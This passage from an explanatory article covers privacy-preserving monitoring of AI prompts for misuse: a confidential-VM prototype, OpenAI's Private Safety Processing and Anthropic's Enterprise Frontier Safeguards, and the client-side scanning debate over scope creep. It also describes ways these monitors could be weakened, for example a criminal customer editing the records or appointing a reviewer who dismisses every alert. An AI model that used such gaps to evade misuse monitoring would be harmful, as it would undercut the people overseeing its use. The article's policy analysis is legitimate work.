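The post also suggests that a good appeals process allows a more sensitive classifier, which catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms. In the earlier example, though, about 10,000 false alerts would already need an appeal or a review, and most customers would be annoyed at having to clear their name even once.

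An open-source prototype of the system runs example plans in a Tinfoil confidential virtual machine. It isn't ready for private data because anyone can sign in as either party and read what both have submitted. A reboot may also delete the plans and data. Nobody with a reason to defeat it has tested it yet. The prototype shows that the steps can work together, but not how much misuse such a monitor would catch or how often it would be wrong.

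### Letting customers hold the records

OpenAI and Anthropic are developing commercial systems that also analyze several requests together. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, prompts stay on the customer's own machines or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems read related requests together, and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text in an appeal.

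OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September, together with a technical paper. In August, OpenAI didn't mention attestation or explain how customers could check the software that reads their prompts. Even if customers hold the keys, that software has to decrypt the text. Unless customers can verify the software, they have to trust OpenAI that it releases only a category and a severity. The system doesn't cover consumer versions of ChatGPT.

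Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic worked on it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Representatives of large financial institutions spent months discussing with Anthropic what automated review could see and when, if ever, a person could look. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes a requirement that the human reviewer be one of the customer's own people.

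This arrangement seems sensible for a bank worried about one dishonest employee, but it is less suitable if the customer itself is dishonest. A criminal group with a business account could edit the records or appoint a reviewer who dismissed every alert. Anthropic would presumably need to check who its customers are before giving them this option, and also check that the records are complete.

### Does scanning for one thing lead to scanning for more?

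The best-known objection to all these systems comes from the debate over client-side scanning. In client-side scanning, software on a user's device checks messages or photos before encrypting or uploading them. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple would be able to view copies of the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check them before Apple reported the user to NCMEC.

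Security researchers and civil liberties groups replied that the software would work just as well with fingerprints of protest posters. They argued that once the system existed, a government could demand additions to the list, and Apple would find it harder to refuse than when it could say it had no such system. Apple said it would refuse, but it postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. The following year, Apple itself argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance and create demand for searches of other encrypted systems.

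The objection applies at least as strongly to AI classifiers. Apple's 2021 software could only recognise pictures similar to ones already on a list, whereas a language model can look for almost anything someone can describe in a sentence. Changing its target from "plans to make a biological weapon" to "plans to attend a demonstration" requires no new technology.

Supporters of verifiably scoped monitoring can reasonably reply that, in their system, the change would need the customer's signature, and the old plan would remain in force without it. If a provider also put its rules in a public log, outsiders could see when they changed. This should make it much harder for a company to widen the search secretly. Apple's 2021 plan had some protection of this kind, since Apple said it would use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. However, users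 had no say in which fingerprints went on the list.

How much a signature requirement protects users depends on who signs. A bank's lawyers can read a plan and refuse an unreasonable change. A person using a free chatbot would probably get a notice with an "Accept" button, and would lose the service if they refused. An independent body could sign for consumers, but somebody would have to choose it, and governments might pressure it too.

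A public log also helps less if the provider keeps its rules secret and logs only a hash of them. Outsiders can then tell that the rules changed, but not whether the change involved a chemical formula or the name of a political party.

A government can widen the rules by law even if they are fully public. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, warns that the US Congress may pass the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child abuse material, as part of its annual defence bill. Mullin, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the act threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging, and objects that the defence bill leaves little room for debate or changes. People can oppose a public law in ways they can't oppose a secret order, but they may lose, and by then the scanning system would already be in place.

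The strength of the objection depends on what the new system replaces. Anthropic's business customers would otherwise have to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, so encrypted records that allow only limited queries would give them more privacy than they have now. PCC currently doesn't report its users at all, so the same system would reduce their privacy and start building the infrastructure that critics feared in 2021. Apple could probably justify noisy totals and temporary sanctions on tokens, since neither requires it to keep prompts or know who wrote them. It would need a much stronger reason to keep sealed conversations.
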